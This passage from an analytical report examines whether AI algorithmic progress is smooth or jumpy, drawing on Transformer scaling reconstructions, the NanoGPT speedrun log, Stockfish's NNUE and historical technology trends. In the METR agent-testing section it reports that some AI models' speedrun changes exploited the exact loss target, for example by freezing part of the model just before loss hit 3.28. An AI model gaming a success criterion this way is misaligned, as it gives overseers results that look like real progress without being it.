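| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

In this reconstruction, two changes accounted for 88 percent of the log gain. The result still differs from Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5, which the team says could come from errors in the exponents, data selection, tokenisers or many small innovations they didn't test.

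These numbers come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier calculation gave 6,930x for the same period, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives that figure. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed at around 90 percent.

Premise 1 is that each gain was small compared with the total. This holds for most improvements in the reconstruction but not for the Transformer, whose gain is larger than all the others combined, even on a log scale.

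### How one discovery can look like many

A single scale-dependent discovery can produce years of apparently steady progress. Leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose the rest falls as $A C^{-a}$ under an old method and as $B C^{-b}$ under a new one, with $b$ larger than $a$. To match a new-style model trained with compute $C$, someone using the old method would need an amount $C_{\text{old}}$ such that

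$$A\,C_{\text{old}}^{-a} = B\,C^{-b}$$

Solving for $C_{\text{old}}$ and dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

The fitted exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer give a value of about 0.39 for $b/a - 1$, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

Suppose that a new architecture saves a factor of 10 when it first appears, and that the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year. The saving is 17x after one year, 29x after two years and nearly 150x after five, which is a straight line on a log scale. This growth comes from using the same improvement with more compute, but someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that researchers had found a new 1.7x improvement every year.

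The apparent rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The models' advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2x however much compute is used.

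The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to recognise images with 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halves about every three weeks. Effective compute is ambiguous in the same way, since it also depends on a reference method. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency as equal in value to 1 percent more training compute, but they caution that this equivalence would not hold if algorithmic progress depended on scale.

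Records of past models provide little evidence about which explanation is right. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from a wider set of tests, couldn't examine scale dependence because its starting models didn't cover a wide enough range of compute.

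### Punctuated discovery and smooth progress

If the reconstruction is right, two ideas accounted for most of the improvement over about a decade, with small refinements in between. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that ran the experiments, suggests that compute scaling may explain apparent algorithmic progress "rather than many incremental innovations". In that case, a forecaster who attributed the smooth curve to averaging over hundreds of independent discoveries would have been wrong about its cause.

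Yet users and competitors could have seen smooth progress, because compute grew steadily and the gains from the two discoveries grew in proportion to it. This resembles the case in which many gains share a steady cause. It supports a forecast of smooth progress only while compute keeps growing steadily, and it does not rule out a jump from a new discovery as large as the Transformer.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much of the gain depended on growing compute, using figures from an earlier version of the reconstruction. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold at the compute levels developers actually used, but only 155-fold for training runs held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold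 gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so a developer who already had the Transformer and never bought more compute would have seen much less progress.

Steady compute growth can spread out the gains that follow a discovery, but not the immediate gain from switching to the new method. According to Forethought, the Transformer's extrapolated advantage over an LSTM was already about 91x at the compute used for the first Transformer in 2017. That equals about six years of progress at 2.1x a year, the average rate in the latest reconstruction. AI Impacts' test uses the rate before the jump, so if progress before 2017 was slower than average, the Transformer would represent more than six years of progress and might come close to the test's ten-year threshold.

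Other estimates of that first step are smaller or less direct. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at 7.2x, with a range of 3.3x to 45.7x, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate they estimate. But their equation gives the Transformer almost the same advantage at every size, so it would miss most of what Gundlach and colleagues found. They also cite an experiment by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in which a 2017 Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 translation model, but that gain covers three years of work on one task.

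A discovery whose benefit grows with scale produces a bigger jump the later it comes. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, the first developer to adopt it would, on these extrapolations, have immediately gained a factor of several hundred. Forethought doubts that such an idea could stay hidden for long, because larger training runs make its advantage more obvious. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

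Gundlach and colleagues see the opposite risk, that researchers may reject an idea because it looks modest in small experiments, or even makes small models worse, before anyone tests it in the large models where alone it might be valuable. If an architecture improved with scale as the Transformer did and only broke even at a thousandth of frontier compute, it would give a gain of about 15x at the frontier. Developers who test at several sizes would see its advantage growing before they reached the frontier, so the risk of a surprise depends largely on how they choose their experiments.

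### Mixture-of-experts models and data

The reconstruction treats the mixture-of-experts design as a constant 2x gain. Forethought argues that this is too low, citing *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a 7x gain over dense models at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates 20x at $10^{20}$. In both papers the advantage grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely, since the higher one applies to runs with a hundredth of the compute.

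Replacing 2x with 7x in the reconstruction would raise the total from 3,360x to about 11,800x, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' figure. Three scale-dependent changes, instead of two, would then account for about 97 percent of the log gain. Progress would be slightly less concentrated, but still far from a series of small independent gains. Mixture-of-experts models would also no longer be an example of zero growth, because their advantage over dense Transformers would increase with scale.

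Better data is a rival explanation for some of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions, since loss isn't comparable across datasets. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Much of the data gain came from filtering web pages more carefully, for example by training a classifier to pick out text that improves performance.

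Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Their efficiency figures fit this description less well. The separate gains of 12x and 3.7x multiply to 44x, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Some of that difference may be noise, but Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall within a single recipe.

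A 12-fold data gain would more than account for the 6.5-fold gap in the reconstruction. It would also give premise 1 some support, because developers improve datasets in many separate steps. The gain might depend on scale, though, and fade as training runs grow. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought likewise cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

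Epoch AI thinks data and scale dependence both matter. It notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

### How far the experiments reach

The main weakness of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the paper extends the curves as far as $10^{23}$. Nobody trained an LSTM near the compute at which it is projected to fall hundreds of times behind.

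Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects on the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25 percent in each direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The estimated gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress throughout this range, so the finding that progress was concentrated in them is much firmer than the figure of 3,360x.

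That finding might not hold if the LSTM did badly because it was poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. A similar problem arose with the SGD optimiser, which researchers long thought far inferior for training Transformers until better settings reduced the gap to less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues did try a two-layer LSTM and one with dropout, a common technique against overfitting, but both did worse than the version they used.

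Earlier research on scaling exponents is divided. In 2021, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs when modelling speech. But in 2022, Yamini Bansal and colleagues found little difference in scaling between several translation architectures, including one that mixed LSTM and Transformer parts.

The experiments may also understate some improvements. The models process only 128 tokens at a time, and both rotary encoding and the Transformer itself may help more with long texts. The comparison also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was equivalent to about a 10x increase in training compute, though it requires more computation for every answer.

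The most important omission for the argument from accumulation is systems improvements. FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so these experiments would show no gain from it or from a better parallelism scheme. The speedrun measures training time, so its results include such savings.

These omitted improvements may have helped compute grow smoothly, and the scale-dependent gains relied on that growth. Patel and Han argue that work on models, including kernels such as FlashAttention, mainly made larger amounts of compute usable by removing limits on memory, speed and stability. If they are right, the Transformer's growing advantage depended partly on a long series of engineering improvements that a comparison of FLOP can't measure.

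## Public logs of step-by-step optimisation

The NanoGPT speedrun is the most detailed public record of engineering improvements accumulating. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), by the contest's founder, lists the time, date and change for each early record, nearly always with a log of the run. The rules fix the chips, the training text and a target loss of 3.28, and leave almost everything else open. Because training is partly random, contestants must repeat their runs until the result passes a statistical test at the 1 percent level.

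METR counted 77 records and a 31-fold speed-up in the contest in March 2026, and 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up by April. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a secondary source, puts the best human time at 79.7 seconds and reports that an automated system from the developer Recursive AI then reached 77.5 seconds, which would be about 35 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

### Large early steps and small later ones

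The 76 steps up to March 2026 average 4.6 percent, but they were far from equal. Five of them supplied almost half of the total log gain:

| Record | Date | Change | Minutes before and after | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | Four changes to the architecture and its starting values | 22.3 to 15.2 | 11% |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 10% |
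| 12 | 19 November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 10% |
| 9 | 6 November 2024 | New connections between layers and other tweaks | 10.8 to 8.2 | 8% |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 | 7% |

The other 71 steps average 2.6 percent. The log fits Premise 1 well, since no single step dominates the total as the Transformer did in the laboratory reconstruction. However, the gains vary more than in the earlier worked examples. Their standard deviation is about 1.8 times their mean, so forty independent gains a year would give a yearly spread of about 28 percent instead of 16 percent.

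Progress was also very uneven over time. No new record was set for four months after the second. Then, in the 46 days from 4 October to 19 November 2024, ten records cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 5.03, more than half of the total improvement over the 22 months when measured on a log scale. By January 2025 the time was about three minutes, and it stayed close to that until July. Some observers thought the contest was effectively over. The record fell by another fifth over the next three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

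Neither the autumn of 2024 nor the spring of 2025 contained an enormous discovery. Extrapolating from the autumn would have produced a forecast that was much too optimistic, and from the spring, a forecast of no progress at all.

### Four of the changes

Muon shows how an algorithmic improvement can depend on careful engineering. For each matrix of parameters, training produces a matrix of proposed corrections, $G$. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength:

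$$G = U S V^{T}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the directions and $S$ holds the strengths. If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, they dominate the update. Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths roughly equal, so it replaces $G$ with something close to $UV^{T}$.

Splitting the matrix exactly at every step would make the optimiser too slow to be useful. Muon instead scales $G$ down and applies five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Each round changes every strength $s$ to

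$$3.4445\,s - 4.775\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

Over five steps, a direction with strength 0.1 changes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A direction that starts at 1 ends at 0.70. The result is approximate, but Jordan found that the remaining variation hardly matters. He reports that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text as one trained with the usual optimiser, and that Muon adds less than 2 percent to the running time.

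Muon's first record was a 1.26x improvement. Two later records refined Muon and spread its overhead across the chips, bringing the combined improvement to 1.63x, or 14 percent of the total log gain. Muon is the contest's biggest improvement if the three records are counted as one, but only the fifth biggest if they are counted separately.

The fifth record, the biggest single improvement, combines four changes. Contestants padded the table that turns tokens into numbers, switched to a simpler function inside each layer, set some parameters to zero at the start, and rescaled the numbers that attention compares. The log gives only one time for all four, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If they contributed equally, each gave a speedup of about 1.10x.

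FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool for writing fast kernels for unusual attention patterns. Before record 12, the model processed text in chunks of 1,024 tokens and compared each token with every earlier one in its chunk. With FlexAttention, it could process about 64,000 tokens at once and skip comparisons that the contestants had ruled out. Training time fell by 30 percent. METR judged that the tool is sophisticated, but that the contestant essentially just adopted it.

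A later and much smaller change sped up Muon's arithmetic. Muon multiplies a matrix by its mirror image, and the top-right half of the result is a copy of the bottom-left. A new kernel computes one half and copies it, which saved about a second. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists this among 16 changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each, 28 seconds in all. The main contributor doesn't work in AI and had been tinkering with language models in his spare time for six months. He couldn't fully explain why, in one of the changes, giving the model 56 or 72 adjustable weights for its connections made it noticeably faster than 64.

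The kernel for Muon would have been useless before Muon existed, so these gains aren't independent in the way premise 2 assumes. This dependence may still have made progress steadier. Contestants were still finding savings in Muon a year after its first record, so some of its benefit arrived gradually.

### Borrowed ideas and new ones

A researcher at METR, with the help of an AI model, reviewed the code for every record and rated how deep each idea was. A shallow idea is something like upgrading a library or tuning a setting. A moderate one takes expertise, a deep one is novel or brings in something unexpected from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. Measured on a log scale, shallow and moderate ideas together account for 88 percent of the speed-up.

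The ratings seem a little too low for recent work, since nobody can yet know which of the latest ideas other developers will adopt. Deep ideas also kept appearing. Record 58 introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent, and record 62 combined a 2017 technique with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

METR's other classification, by where each idea came from, matters more for the argument from accumulation. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. On a log scale, imports therefore supplied about 55 percent of the total speedup and inventions about 14 percent. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

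The contest's steep early curve mostly shows how fast people can collect improvements that researchers elsewhere had spent years finding. Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun allows for this by spreading the gains over 2019 to 2026, which gives an efficiency gain of about 1.6x a year, compared with 15x in the contest's first eight months.

Borrowed ideas can also be much easier to adopt than to discover. Adopting FlexAttention was easy for the contestant only because engineers had already written it, and rotary position encoding takes a few lines to copy, however hard it was to invent. If most of the speed-up came from shallow steps, that shows borrowing is easy, but it is little evidence of whether the original discoveries were small or large.

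### The cost of one more percent

In July 2026 METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the records the contributors had described, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. Doubling the speed takes about 70 such improvements, or about 1,100 hours at that rate.

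The cost barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. That is surprising, because one would expect the easiest savings to go first. METR describes the relationship with a standard model of research:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the speed of training, $\dot{A}/A$ is its proportional growth rate, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as speed rises. If $\beta$ were 1, each 1% gain in speed would take twice as much research effort after speed had doubled. METR's estimates imply a $\beta$ near zero, though METR doubts that the effort needed for each 1% gain would stay constant over a wider range.

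The average number of hours per unit of gain was stable over any long stretch, even though the AI model's estimates showed essentially no correlation between the hours behind a record and the size of its gain. This is the contest's best evidence for averaging. No record after the nineteenth contributed more than 8 percent. Once contestants had used up the ideas they could borrow, progress per hour of work was about as regular as premise 2 implies.

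Regular progress per hour of work becomes regular progress per month only if people keep working at a steady rate. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the speed-up, so the contest depends on a small group of people who have other commitments. The estimate of effort is also fragile, because it relies on two people's memories and on a model's estimates of how difficult each idea was, based on the finished code. One contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting for a change that the model estimated at about 7 hours.

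Both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about thirty ideas over three days, and only the new form of attention in record 58 worked. A log of records leaves out these failures. It also leaves out setbacks, since an entry that makes training slower isn't a record. Some of the smoothness of any such curve comes from this selection, and some comes from contestants choosing how much to put into one entry. Record 20, for example, combined at least five changes from six people. If a company kept its changes private and released them once a year, the same progress would look like a series of jumps.

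The recent times are less exact than they look. Chips differ slightly, so a contestant first reruns the old record on the new machine. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, the rerun took 86.74 and the new version took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the difference of 0.52 from the official time and recorded 85.58. Each official time depends on a chain of earlier subtractions, which matters when a new record improves on the last by only half a second.

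### Records by AI agents

The four records that METR attributes partly to AI came from systems companies had built for this kind of research, not from general coding assistants. Hiverge's system improved how the chips share work and how some connections in the model are initialised. Locus combined several operations into one kernel, and Aster improved how kernels read memory. Station, built by Dualverse AI, changed the learning rate and started training on shorter texts. It also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

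METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. This is weak evidence that AI agents have shallower ideas than people, because most human records from the same period look similar.

METR then tested six models itself, each starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing over five days. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 found a speedup that held up in repeated tests. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, comparable to one or two human records. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some of the rest because it exploited the exact target, for example by freezing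 part of the model just before the loss reached 3.28.

To compare agents with people, METR calculates an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value only below this budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1 percent gain from human work cost $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments took up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs.

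AI agents have improved quickly at this task. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the code for each record and asked them to find the next improvement. Without hints, they recovered less than 20 percent of the human speed-up. By August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had results from 153 runs on a separate track for optimisers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. In an earlier round, Prime Intellect, which sells computing power for AI training, found that agents searched settings and combined known methods well but needed new human records to keep improving.

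For premise 4, the size of these gains matters less than how often they might occur. Even Recursive's reported record was an improvement of under 3 percent, too small to call a jump. But if agents could find such gains at any hour and for a tenth of the price, progress would be faster without any individual step becoming larger.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

A training run can finish sooner because it needs fewer FLOP or because the chips perform them faster. Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record needed, and concluded that almost all of the speed-up came from needing fewer FLOP. Everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1.

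Jordan's own numbers are consistent with this. By early 2025 the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, and the text needed had fallen from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. The time per token had therefore improved by a factor of only about 1.1. This check is rough because the FLOP per token also changed somewhat.

Systems improvements contributed more than the net factor of 1.1. Spreading Muon's overhead across the chips, upgrading PyTorch and storing some numbers in a shorter format gave 1.16x, 1.09x and 1.05x, which multiply to 1.33x. For the total to be only 1.1x, other changes must have made the chips work less efficiently. Muon itself did so at first, and engineers then recovered the lost time. Much of the systems work in the log seems to have been of this kind, reducing the overhead of a better algorithm.

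The starting point also left little to gain. Karpathy's 2024 code already had fast attention kernels and other optimisations. To estimate what such work had achieved before then, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and 2024. The original cost perhaps $50,000. Computing had become about ten times cheaper, and Karpathy's version needed about a third as many FLOP, so one would expect a cost of

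$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{10 \times 3} \approx \$1{,}670$$

Karpathy paid $672. If the original cost $43,000 to $50,000, the unexplained factor is between 2.1 and 2.5, and Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of roughly 2.25. He warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain might be anywhere from nothing to about ninefold.

The cost has since fallen much further. In January 2026, Karpathy reported matching GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using many improvements from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). He put the original cost at $43,000, so the cost fell about 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year. If computing became ten times cheaper over that period, better software, algorithms and data would account for the remaining 60x or so.

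Whitfill calculates that training a GPT-2 model on the same hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019, whereas Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen by about 75x. According to METR, the two roughly agree that algorithmic efficiency has improved by 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Over seven years that compounds to between 27x and 41x, so the remaining 17x to 26x in Whitfill's total must come from faster computation.

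The difference probably comes from how each treats hardware. An H100 is fastest with short, low-precision numbers. Code from 2019 that used longer numbers would run very slowly on it, and Whitfill counts the switch to shorter ones as a gain on fixed hardware, along with better attention kernels. Gundlach starts from what developers paid in 2019 and first removes the fall in the price of a FLOP. His prices assume that each generation of chips runs in its fast format, so he attributes much of the same gain to hardware. Multiplying Whitfill's 707x by the improvement in chips would therefore count part of that improvement twice.

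Systems improvements matter under either estimate, but they are unlikely to keep accumulating indefinitely, because number formats can't keep halving in length and utilisation can't exceed 100%.

### Larger models and a fixed finish line

The speedrun's model is tiny by current standards, so its gains may not carry over to larger models. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the latest version up about twelve times, to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense sentence completion and cost 2.5 times less to train than Karpathy's version. At the original size, the same code was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the starting point. On a log scale, about 70 percent of the gain therefore carried over, though the first figure compares the cost of reaching a test score and the second compares the time taken to reach a given loss.

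Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at larger sizes, particularly those that impose extra structure on the model. But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, have adopted Muon. Gundlach found no change in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with scale, as the Transformer's does in his team's experiments. The speedrun is poorly suited to finding one, because a change that gives no benefit at its single size of 124 million parameters would never set a record, even if it helped at 100 billion.

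Because the target is fixed, contestants never train a better model, so the contest also can't show whether any ability appears suddenly as models improve. Testing this requires a log in which performance can rise.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program, has a log of this kind. Volunteers propose small changes to its code, and a shared testing system plays thousands of games between the versions with and without each change. The developers accept it only if the results pass a statistical test. They measure playing strength in Elo points. If one version is $D$ points stronger than another, its expected score per game is

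$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Elo points add up from one version to the next, much as log gains do.

For years Stockfish improved mainly through small changes to its search and to its hand-written rules for judging positions. When the developers released Stockfish 11 in January 2020, they announced that it was 50 Elo points stronger than the previous version, which was almost 14 months old. The gain works out to about 44 points a year.

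In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") to judge chess positions. A chess program examines millions of positions, most of which differ from the one before by a single move. NNUE reuses most of its first layer's calculations from one position to the next, so it is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. In the developers' test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was 93 Elo points stronger, for an expected score of 63 percent. In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

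One change had thus produced two years of progress at the earlier rate. It stands out in a log of tiny gains, and nobody could have predicted it from the size of the previous changes. It is still well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, which is ten years of progress at that rate, or about 440 points.

NNUE itself developed more gradually. Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda later adapted it for Stockfish. As with FlexAttention in the speedrun, the large step came from importing work that others had already done. Stockfish's record of accepted changes contained no sign of it beforehand, but people who followed computer shogi had been able to watch NNUE develop for two years.

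## Trend data from past technologies and frontier models

A neural network gave Stockfish two years of chess progress in a single step. AI Impacts has collected an unusually broad set of cases that helps show how often other technologies have made such jumps. Its researchers looked for developments that might have been abrupt, such as the cotton gin, penicillin and the atomic bomb, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each development, they chose a metric, gathered historical data and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, though the post announcing the results also gives the number as 37.

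They found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead. Ten of these were worth over a century of earlier progress and clearly departed from the trend:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
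| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
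| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The remaining 48 also showed jumps of more than ten years, but the trends before them were too short, sparse or noisy for the jumps to mean much. Book production data, for instance, have only one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily be a century ahead of the trend by chance.

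These results don't give a base rate that a forecaster could apply to AI, because the researchers deliberately picked trends they thought might contain jumps. They describe their rates as a loose upper bound. Even that bound depends on whether one counts trends or years. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one clear jump of over a century. But many of the trends are very long, and the average rate was about one such jump per thousand years, which would give a 2 percent chance over two decades. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, so that figure is probably too low for a modern technology. Katja Grace, who wrote up the results for AI Impacts, concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

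On average, the clear jumps of over a century's progress accounted for 16 percent of a trend's total progress on a log scale. This is close to Christiano's guess that jumps account for about 10 percent of log progress on problems people care about. The comparison is loose because his guess would also include much smaller jumps, and he wasn't thinking of trends chosen for their jumps.

Jumps were much more common in the 16 trends that measured features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Some of the record-breakers were of little practical use. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, apparently without ever filling its cargo holds, and the German army seems to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. This supports Cotra's argument that big sudden gains are rarer in things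 that many people are already trying hard to improve. Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well because they depended on newly discovered physics, and by the time anyone understood that they were possible, they were already worth a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

The study offers less support for the idea that averaging over many parts makes progress smooth. If that were the main reason, trends that depend on a single physical property should be jumpier than trends in complicated machines. Grace expected this too. The eight trends closest to basic physics weren't especially jumpy, but eight are too few to settle the matter.

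### The first transatlantic flight and AlexNet

Passenger liners had gradually become faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919. Their modified bomber took about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. But aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts found no jump in the airspeed record equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate until 1956.

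The transatlantic speed record jumped when aeroplanes gained enough range to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, but early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. If the Wright aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for the next 16 years but still couldn't make the crossing, so when one did, all those gains showed up in the record at once.

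Someone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so a forecaster watching rockets improve could have predicted that the transatlantic speed record would jump when rockets first had the range. Smooth engineering gains can therefore produce a jump in any metric that counts a technology only once it meets a minimum requirement, such as enough range to cross the Atlantic.

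Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose steadily apart from a notable point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. The data end two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

The other was image recognition, where AlexNet is the usual example of a breakthrough. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every entry in the annual ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent, while every other team was still at 25 percent or worse. That put the contest 3 years ahead of trend by error rate, 4 by the logarithm of the error rate and 6 by its reciprocal. The last two measures make more sense, because cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 1 is much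 harder than cutting it from 50 percent to 49.

These figures are weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. The trend before AlexNet is based on only two annual contests, too few to show whether progress was linear, exponential or neither. To count as a discontinuity, a result also had to be ten years ahead of the trend, which was almost impossible. AlexNet improved the error rate by about nine percentage points, or roughly four years of progress at the old rate, which put it three years ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to cut the error rate almost to zero. Its absence from the list of discontinuities is therefore compatible with Karpathy's description of it as a leap.

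### Steps in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Frontier language models have a longer and broader record. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind it, which assumes that a model's ability is a single number. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

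where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the results together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

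The best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Seventeen models set a new record after GPT-4, by 2.1 points on average. The two largest gains came from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of its first two reasoning models, which raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1, which raised it by another 6.0 that December. No other gain exceeded 3.2 points.

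According to Epoch AI, the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The o1-mini step equaled about ten months of progress at the earlier rate, or five at the later one. Together, the two steps added 12.7 points in six months, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate, which put the record roughly 13 months ahead of the earlier trend. A discontinuity of ten years at that rate would have required a gain of about 80 points, more than twice the total rise since GPT-4.

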